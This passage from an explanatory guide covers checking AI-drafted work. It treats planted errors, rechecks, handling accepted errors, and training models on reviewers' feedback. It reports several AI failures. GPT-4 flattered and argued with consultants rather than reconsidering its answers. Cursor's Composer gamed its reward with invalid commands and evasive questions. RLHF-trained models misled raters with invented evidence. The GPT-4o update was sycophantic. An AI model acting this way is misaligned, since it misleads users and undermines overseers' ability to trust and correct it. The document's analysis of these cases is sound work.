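Becker and colleagues measured this side effect by having people search screens of shapes for rare targets. Planting extra screens that each contained a target improved detection on the ordinary screens. In a version with two kinds of target, though, people got no better at finding a kind that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the planted screens, but didn't examine more shapes overall. An office that plants only swapped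 digits may therefore train its reviewers to find only swapped digits.

Planting can still be a worthwhile remedy, since few others have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases in breast screening did not detect more cancers than using two readers.

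### When planted errors are too easy

Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. Someone who changes "$4.2 billion" to "$2.4 billion" may leave a sentence nearby that only makes sense with the original figure. When the AI makes the mistake, it usually writes the rest of the paragraph to match. People also tend to plant mistakes that a reviewer with similar training will think of, rather than the unexpected ones that cause trouble in real work.

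The measured detection rate can depend heavily on which errors are planted. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, although no such difference had appeared in the pilot. If 90% of an office's planted errors were like those in the billing task and the rest were like those in the other, it would measure a detection rate of 68%, but with equal numbers of each, it would measure 42% for the same reviewers. The office should therefore report results separately for each kind of error and weight them by how often the AI makes each kind.

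### Rechecking approved work

An audit of approved drafts avoids this problem, because any errors it finds are real ones that a reviewer missed. Combined with the reviewer's own finds, it also gives an estimate of the detection rate:

*d* = errors caught / (errors caught + estimated errors among approved drafts).

Suppose a reviewer handles 200 briefs, correctly rejects 8 and approves 192. A second person rechecks 50 of the approved briefs and finds errors in 2, or 4%. That suggests about 8 flawed briefs among the 192, so the reviewer caught roughly half of the flawed briefs. But finding 2 in 50 is consistent with a true rate from 1% to 13%, so the reviewer could have caught anywhere from about 24% to 79% of them.

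Planted errors and rechecks work best together. Planted errors measure the share of errors a reviewer catches more precisely, but they may be easier to catch than real ones. Rechecking gives a rough estimate of the share of real errors caught. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first reviewer's notes. Errors that both reviewers miss will make the first look better than they are.

Rechecks also show whether the AI has changed, which reviewers may not notice when they read one draft at a time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for shifts across many cases, such as a sudden change in how often the AI calls a patient's results abnormal. An office could track how often briefs show rising revenue or have an empty field, and recheck more drafts in any week with an unexplained jump.

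### Comparing review time with reading time

Timing reviews takes less effort than either method and can reveal approvals that came too quickly for a full check. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word memo takes eight minutes to read, so someone who approves it after two didn't read it all, let alone check it. For the brief with nine figures, the quickest full check described earlier takes about nine minutes, so someone who approves it after 90 seconds can't have done one.

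A long review is weak evidence that the checking catches errors, because the reviewer may have been answering email or checking the wrong thing. On-screen activity is also a poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants typed nothing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 43% where they didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking while they weren't typing. An office that rewarded constant activity could discourage reading and thinking.

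Review times are most useful for deciding where to look. If a reviewer's median time falls from ten minutes to three, the drafts may have become easier to check, or the reviewer may have stopped opening the filings. Rechecking 20 of the quickest approvals will often show which happened, though their error rate isn't a fair estimate for all approved work.

### Telling reviewers what they missed

Reviewers need to be told about the errors that tests and rechecks find. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad assistant only when they were told the right answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second half. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but when they did, they recognised the defect more often. Practice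 may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence did not become a better guide to whether they had missed something.

Constantly telling checkers that a draft was fine may do harm, since such feedback is associated with a stronger low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss errors more often when they are rare. Telling checkers which errors they missed is more useful, especially when the feedback includes the page or calculation that would have exposed each one. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable evidence that occasional summaries make the effect worse, but their evidence on summaries comes from a single publication.

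## Dealing with a flawed output that was accepted

When a recheck or a reader finds an error that a reviewer missed, someone may already have used the output. Suppose a client calls the analyst on Thursday to say that Monday's brief gives one company's six-month revenue as its second-quarter revenue. The analyst can correct the number in a minute, but it takes longer to find out who has used it, what else is wrong and why nobody noticed.

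### What to do first

The analyst should first stop further use of the brief by taking it out of the shared folder and holding any message that quotes it, and then work out how far the problem goes. If an AI agent acts on such figures by itself, someone should switch that action off. A false alarm does little harm, because the analyst can undo all of these steps in minutes.

Next, the analyst should tell everyone who received the brief which figure is wrong, what the right one is, and which other figures nobody has rechecked yet. A vague notice such as "Monday's brief may contain errors" would leave each recipient to find the problem. The analyst should also ask recipients where they used or sent the figure, since anyone who copied it into a valuation now has a wrong valuation too. The harm from an escaped error (*c* in the earlier formulas) tends to grow as people use it in further work.

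The analyst should correct the error using the filing, not the draft or the model's explanation of it. The analyst can then look for the same error in earlier briefs, using its cause to decide which ones to check. For example, a mix-up between the quarter and the year to date can't have affected first-quarter briefs, because the two periods are the same in a first-quarter report. Suppose comparing a figure with the right column takes two minutes, and a wrong figure still in use would waste ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of finding the error is above 1 in 300 (2 minutes out of 600).

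The last step is to find out why nobody caught the error. Perhaps nobody checked the output, the check didn't cover this kind of mistake, or the checker misread the evidence. Sometimes the workplace is the cause. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers skipped validation mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

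### The records this depends on

The analyst can take these steps only if someone kept the right records when the office accepted the brief.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The request and the source files the AI received | Whether the instructions or the source caused the error |
| The model, its version and the date | Which other outputs may share the fault |
| The AI's original output and every later version | Whether the AI or a person introduced the error |
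| Who checked which parts, and against what | Why the check passed it |
| Who received the output | Whom to tell |

These gaps are hard to fill later. The same prompt can produce a different answer the second time, and a model's explanation of an old answer is new text, which may be as wrong as the answer was. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that the failures of AI systems that carry out research were often hard to detect from the finished manuscripts, but much easier to find with the full record of the work and the code. For a brief, this means saving the conversation with the model as well as the final file.

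### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to a page on the website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

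The airline had delegated answering customers' questions to a chatbot, and no employee took part in this conversation. Moffatt learned of the error from employees and later sent the airline a screenshot of the reply. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay.

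In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot, and that customers needn't check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02. That included C$125 in tribunal fees, which the airline could have avoided by paying when its employee admitted the mistake.

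Much of the case depended on records. Moffatt had the screenshot. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 per flight.

The Air Canada decision is a small-claims ruling from one Canadian province and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. An analyst's client likewise gets the brief from the firm, so the firm would have trouble blaming the model.

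Updating the chatbot would protect later customers but would not help those who had already received the same answer. The decision mentions no attempt to find them.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces job seekers' obligations. The department agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Near the end, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI for two small jobs: summarising a court case, and completing and formatting citations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books that didn't exist.

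An official had checked links in the references before delivery. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*, a set of emails and working papers, includes the official's list of "formatting issues" from 1 July. The list covers broken links in 11 footnotes. Three led to a "page not found" error, and the others contained a stray space. A broken link doesn't prove that a source is invented, and nothing suggests that these sources were. But checking the links couldn't show whether the sources existed or supported the report.

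An academic who studies welfare found that the report cited two invented books under a real scholar's name and gave the wrong title for an article. The academic told a journalist, who wrote to the department on 22 August. Five days later the journalist wrote again to point out that the report misspelled a judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. The correspondence is in another release, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*.

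Deloitte apologised at once but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. The department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the likely cause, although the firm had told the Department of Finance this in writing on 2 September. The cause mattered because correcting spelling and dates would fix badly copied citations, but if an AI had completed them, every citation and quotation it had worked on was suspect, including the court summary.

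A spreadsheet among the released papers marks each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required". The problems include sources that the checker couldn't find, a parliamentary report credited to the wrong committee, and two authors with their first names swapped. A reader who checked only that a source of roughly that name existed would have missed the last two problems.

The department demanded the final instalment back, which was A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. After Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a separate review, the firm corrected the citations, rewrote the court summary and disclosed the AI tools used on the code. Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology "that appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department's web page for the report, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance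 Review* (2025), records another round of corrections in February 2026, so the earlier ones were incomplete.

### When the first correction is too narrow

A year later Deloitte had to correct another report, for the state of Western Australia. The state had paid A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread.

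In October 2026, internet users found invented references in Deloitte's report, and the government ordered changes (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). Deloitte called the errors minor. Guardian Australia then looked at the sums in the appendix, where two costs that added up to A$659 million were given a total of A$399 million (Stanciuc, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, 2026). The government asked for a quick refund, although it had been assured that the errors didn't affect the modelling or findings. In November it suspended Deloitte from state government work (Cedar News, *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI*, 2026).

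The invented references were evidence that the checking had failed, and a failed check lets through errors of every kind, whether AI or a person made them. That is a reason to search widely for other errors. Nobody has shown that AI produced the wrong total, for example, and a person could easily have made the same mistake. Adding up the columns would have caught it in a few minutes.

The search should also cover other work. Six weeks after the 2025 apology, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a similar allegation, that a healthcare report for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. If the allegation is right, searching the firm's recent reports for nonexistent sources could have found the fake studies before a journalist did.

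### Repairing, asking again or redoing

Correcting the existing draft is usually the quickest way to fix a wrong figure. The analyst has already opened the filing, so the right number is on the screen and takes a few seconds to type in. Rechecking all nine figures by the method described earlier takes about 9 minutes. A new draft needs the same check, plus 6 minutes for instructions and waiting, and it may contain new errors.

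Asking the model again makes more sense when the error affects much of the text. If three paragraphs of the brief explain a rise in margins that never happened, correcting the number leaves the false explanation in place. The analyst can start a new conversation with the verified figures and leave out the old draft, so that the model doesn't build on the old argument. This is a sensible precaution, but it hasn't been tested.

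There is a point at which doing the job by hand is quicker. If each new draft takes 15 minutes to get and check, and a share *p* of drafts are good enough, the expected time until one passes is

15/*p* minutes.

Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes, so asking again is quicker on average only while *p* is above one in six. The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a model can make the same mistake every time. After two failures on the same point, the analyst should assume that *p* is lower than it first seemed. Writing by hand is also better when nobody can tell which parts of the draft are sound.

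When a reference turns out to be invented, the writer should first remove it and check whether the claim still has any support. Searching instead for a real source that happens to agree means choosing evidence to fit the conclusion. Deloitte told the department that its corrections didn't change any finding or recommendation. This could well be true if no finding depended on the invented sources, but Deloitte didn't specify in its letter which findings had relied on them. There was reason to ask, because the journalist had alleged in the first message that the report cited a real article in support of a design principle, although the article argued against strict conditions on welfare.

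### When the model argues back

Many people who suspect a mistake ask the model about it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Warwick, examines what can happen next. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who used GPT-4 to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment.

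When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

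Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. The second objection is more serious because, if several brands are defensible, a model that stands by its choice isn't necessarily resisting correction. Counting the model's tactics also doesn't show how often they changed anyone's mind. The study is therefore evidence that a model can respond to a challenge by arguing more instead of reconsidering its answer, but it is weaker evidence of how today's models behave.

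Models can also fail in the opposite way. Axios describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot agrees that it was wrong and then makes another error. A model that gives in to every challenge will abandon correct figures too. The analyst therefore can't judge whether a figure is right from the model's confident defence or apology.

It is more useful to ask which page and column the figure came from, and then open the filing. The researchers similarly advise checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest asking for neutral, academic answers and having separate AI models criticise the output. A separate model has no earlier answer of its own to stay consistent with, but it may make the same mistake, as the study by Shi and colleagues showed.

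### Who caught the errors at the X-ray beamline

Luthra and colleagues kept every message from three experiments in which one scientist worked with a team of AI agents, so they could trace how errors were discovered. The team used X-rays to map nanoparticle films at Brookhaven National Laboratory for more than 50 hours in total. A lead agent passed work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed data, chose the next point to measure and drew plots. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8.

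Afterwards a newer model went through the transcripts and identified 392 corrections. These are the totals for the three experiments.

| | Introduced the error | Caught it first | Reported the fix in a later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 (5%) | 57 (15%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Lead agent | 190 (48%) | 176 (45%) | 74 (19%) |
| Specialist agents | 145 (37%) | 159 (41%) | 70 (18%) |
| None identified | 36 (9%) | none | 247 (63%) |

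In 146 of those 247 cases, there was nothing to fix except a mistaken belief, such as a misread result. In another 89, the error was corrected and the fix reported in the same message. In the remaining 12, the transcripts show no fix.

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught 15% of the errors, often by looking at a plot. In the third experiment, the scientist wanted the instrument to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The plot, however, showed that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, which checking the setting alone would not have revealed. The agent that chose the points then found the fault in its program and corrected it.

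The agents caught the scientist's mistakes too, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. In about 63% of corrections, at least two participants were involved in making, catching or fixing the error. So someone can notice that a result looks wrong without being able to trace the cause. For example, a client may see at once that a company's revenue can't have doubled, and the analyst can then find the column the figure came from.

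The lead agent caught 88 of its own 190 errors, which looks better than Ahuja's results for self-checking. But Luthra and colleagues note that a later message or event may have prompted the agent to look again. An agent that gets a surprising result has new evidence, unlike a model that rereads its answer.

These counts include only errors that somebody caught, so they can't show how many went unnoticed. They also come from one scientist at one instrument, and a model did the sorting. Two models from another company confirmed 84% and 79% of the correction histories, and a person confirmed 18 of the 21 in a sample.

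### How much one error should change

Seeing an AI make an error can put people off using it, even when it is still worth using. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published five experiments in which people chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

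People can regain confidence in an AI tool after it makes a mistake. The same team found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio reported in 2023 that people avoided algorithms less when they saw that an algorithm could learn from its mistakes. An office should be careful about reassuring staff this way, because a language model doesn't normally learn from its mistakes in earlier work. New audits are better evidence that it has improved.

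Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that aversion also depends on people knowing that the AI was wrong. In Dietvorst's experiments, the model forecast better than people did, so abandoning it was a mistake. An analyst who finds an error doesn't yet know whether abandoning the AI would also be a mistake.

A simple formula helps to decide. If every error rate seemed equally likely before the first audit, the best estimate after some random audits is

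(errors found + 1) / (drafts audited + 2).

The table shows what happens when the next random audit finds an error.

| Audits so far | Errors so far | Estimate before | Estimate after one more error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 352 | 0 | 0.28% | 0.56% |
| 400 | 8 | 2.2% | 2.5% |

One error after ten clean audits raises the estimated error rate by seven percentage points. After 400 audits with eight errors, another error raises it by about a quarter of a point, which gives the office no reason to treat the AI differently. In the third row, the estimate stays low, but the office loses the clean record it needed to skip the check on high-stakes briefs.

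When a client reports an error, the analyst should compare it with the number of briefs that have gone out, because a client's report isn't a random audit. If errors escape in 0.85% of briefs, the chance of at least one among 500 is 98.6%, so a single complaint shouldn't surprise the office. Among ten briefs the chance is only 8%, so a complaint is a good reason to audit more.

One error can also mean that something has changed. Suppose the AI normally gets 1% of drafts wrong, and there is a 5% chance that a new version has raised this to 20%. If the first random audit after the update finds an error, the chance that the new version is worse rises to

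(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 51%.

The expected error rate rises from about 2% to nearly 11%. If the chance of such a change had been 0.1%, the same error would have raised that chance to only 2%, and the expected error rate would have risen from 1.0% to 1.4%.

The analyst may learn that an error does more harm than expected, which is a reason to check for longer even if the error rate hardly changes.

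## Using corrections to prevent the same error

Correcting Monday's brief won't stop the AI from making the same mistake in the next one. Preventing that requires a change to the process (the instructions, the tests and who checks what) or to the model. The analyst can change the process the same afternoon. Training the model usually takes longer, affects everyone who uses it, and has side effects that are harder to find.

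### Changing the process

To prevent another mix-up between six-month and second-quarter revenue, the analyst could ask for "revenue for the three months ended 30 June". A short program could also compare each second-quarter figure in the brief with the six-month figure in the filing and flag any match. Until the office knows these changes work, it could require a full check of every second-quarter brief. All three measures take effect with the next brief, and the analyst can undo them in minutes.

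Choosing the right change requires knowing what caused the error. If the record shows only "$8.1 billion changed to $4.2 billion", nobody can tell later whether the AI used the wrong column or the client wanted a subsidiary left out. The analyst should add the cause to each brief's records. The office should also keep the requests that the AI handled correctly, to test the change on.

To test a correction, it is better to run both the old and new instructions on the filings that went wrong than to run only the new ones, because some will come out right by luck. Suppose the AI picks the wrong column half the time on certain filings. If the analyst reruns 20 of the failed requests with the old instructions, about 10 will now be correct although nothing has changed. If the AI gets all 20 right with the new instructions and only 10 with the old ones, the new wording almost certainly helped.

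The analyst then has to check whether the correction causes new errors. An instruction to use only three-month figures could fail on an annual report, where the income statement covers twelve months. The test should include requests the AI used to get right, especially those where the old behaviour was correct.

Small side effects can still go unnoticed. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, limiting final responses to 100 words and the text between steps to 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, according to InfoQ (2026), but broader tests later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days and said it had done harm in combination with other prompt changes.

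An office would struggle to detect a small drop in quality caused by a new instruction. If the share of good drafts falls from 80% to 77%, the office needs about 2,900 drafts from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. Changing one instruction at a time makes the cause of any problem easier to find, and the office should continue its audits after the change.

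An instruction can even make an error more common. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied small language models acting as agents that had to choose one of three items, such as the draft addressed to Sam. The agents often asked which item the user meant when only one fitted the request. The researchers told one model, Qwen2.5-3B, not to ask unnecessary questions. In three runs of 200 tasks, an automated overseer then had to step in 80, 66 and 82 times, compared with 67, 65 and 72 times without the instruction. The instruction clearly didn't help, although the difference in the second run is negligible and the result comes from only one small model.

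Another error in the same project came from the software around the model. In 45% to 67% of tasks, agents asked a reasonable question, received the answer and asked again, because the software hadn't shown them their own first question. Once it did, the repeated questions stopped in both models the researchers tested. Before rewriting an instruction, the analyst should check what the AI received. If a filing lost its column headings when someone pasted it in, rewording the instruction won't restore them.

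### What a log of checked items leaves out

Suppose the AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. The office checks the 200 with the lowest confidence and finds every error among them.

| | Outputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Unchecked | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The log contains only 30 of the 50 errors. Someone who assumes the checked outputs are typical will estimate an error rate of 15%, while someone who assumes the unchecked ones are all correct will estimate 3%.

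The log can also lead the office to fix the wrong problem. The AI might be unsure about blurred scans but confident when it takes a year-to-date total from the wrong column. The log would then consist mostly of errors from blurred scans. If the office eliminated every kind of error in the log, and the 20 unrecorded errors were of other kinds, the next 1,000 outputs would still contain 20 errors, and none of them would be logged.

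A random audit of the unchecked outputs can expose these errors, but a small one may miss them. If 2.5% of unchecked outputs are wrong, an audit of 100 finds 2.5 errors on average, but about 8% of the time it finds none (0.975¹⁰⁰). By the 3/*n* rule, if an audit of 100 finds no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 24 errors among the 800 unchecked outputs.

Each error the audit finds should count as about eight logged errors, because the audit covers one in eight unchecked outputs. If the log has 30 errors and the audit finds two more, the estimated total is 30 + 2 × 8, or 46. Suppose both audit errors are year-to-date totals, and the log has 12 scanning errors and no year-to-date totals. The office would then estimate 16 year-to-date errors and at least 12 scanning errors. An estimate based on two errors is rough, but it is reason enough to look at the year-to-date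 errors first.

### Corrections and approvals as training data

Developers can train a model on people's feedback in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and a corrected brief can be one of the examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the main model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

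Both methods treat a missed error as good work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers fix 60. If the developer uses all 1,000 approved outputs as examples, 40 of those examples will still be wrong.

Those 40 tend to be the errors that are hardest to see. Suppose 50 of the original errors were obvious and 50 were well hidden, and reviewers caught all the obvious ones and 10 of the hidden ones. A new model with the same error rate as the approved outputs would make 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, all of them hidden. If reviewers still catch a fifth of hidden errors, they find 8 and miss 32. The number of errors logged falls from 60 to 8, but the number missed falls only from 40 to 32.

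In the study by Shi and colleagues, people corrected fewer of a model's errors when the model helped them, so using AI to help reviewers could leave more errors in the training data. Training records should therefore distinguish outputs that someone checked against a source, outputs that someone accepted without that check, and outputs that nobody looked at.

Leaving failures out of the training data can also teach a model bad behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for those failures. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

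In a second case, Composer lost points for bad edits but not for asking questions, so it began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the scoring. If Cursor had tracked only bad edits, the drop would have looked like an improvement.

Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours, after testing it for regressions, but other corrections take months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures too often. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, and later traced it mainly to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The scoring for that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76% of the datasets examined.

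The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to answers without it. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and explains that reusing a model's outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit. It removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool as a stopgap. A less noticeable habit, such as using the wrong column, might go undetected for much longer.

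### Models that learned to convince their raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing. They used two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs.

The reading model had two versions. One used a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one built from chatbot users' general preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each reading answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

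| Training | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. People didn't try less hard, since they spent at least as long on the trained models' work. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the raters wrote.

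Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

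The critics reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with human raters, so it is unknown how convincing their model's wrong answers would have been.

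The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-designed training, but it shows what can happen when nobody giving feedback has seen the source. The six-minute analyst also gives feedback without having seen the source. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

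### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The critics accept that training on users' reactions has already gone wrong in deployed products. OpenAI has published two accounts of one such case. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

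OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

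Training that includes users' ratings in the reward can favour flattery even if nobody wants it to. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the release process did not test for. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

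The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model, so a flattering answer could do well in both training and the trial. Ratings given on the spot also can't reflect later effects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but more trusting of the AI.

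OpenAI then used both kinds of correction. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and user trials looked good.

These accounts come from the company itself, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. The company didn't measure how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much came from the other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

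### How small biases grow

Ratings can also be slightly biased without anyone noticing, and training a model on them can make the bias larger. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

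A new group then judged sets of faces with this AI. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "sad" 50% of the time before they started using the AI, 56% on average while using it, and 61% by the last part of the experiment. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answer on each set of faces.

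The bias didn't grow when the same kind of chain contained only people. It did grow, but less, when people saw the AI's answers but believed they came from another person.

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the AI had enlarged the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent, and tested this by training the model on different labels.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were right | Excess of "sad" in the labels | Excess of "sad" in the AI's answers |
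|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The result in the last row occurs because training a model to match as many labels as possible turns a slight preference into a fixed answer. If the labels are random and 53% of them are "sad", a model that always answers "sad" matches 53% of them, while one that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²).

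If reviewers of briefs disagree about when margins are "improving" but approve the word slightly too often, a model trained on their approvals might use it in nearly every unclear case, and the reviewers might come to expect it. Agreeing on a definition would make their labels more consistent, which should keep the bias from growing as much, even if a small bias remains.

In another experiment, by contrast, working with an accurate AI improved people's own judgments. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always right, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only the accurate algorithm, the error fell by 3.6 points. A biased algorithm shifted people's estimates in the direction of its bias, and people underestimated its influence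 on them.

Glickman and Sharot ran their loop only once, without training a second AI on the answers of the people the first had influenced, so their experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing. They also don't know how long the bias lasts. Judging faces after half a second is very different from checking a brief against a filing, because with the filing the analyst can discover that both the AI and their own first impression were wrong.

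### Training on an overseer's corrections

People who supervise AI agents produce a correction each time they step in. Zavattari and colleagues trained models on such corrections to stop them asking needless questions. The overseer was a fixed rule that had access to the intended item for each request. A second automated process measured how much supervision the trained model needed.

People checked only samples of the rule's decisions. One of the researchers and an independent annotator both agreed closely with the rule, scoring 0.93 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study is therefore good evidence about training on accurate corrections, but not about what happens when a tired supervisor misses errors or corrects something that was right.

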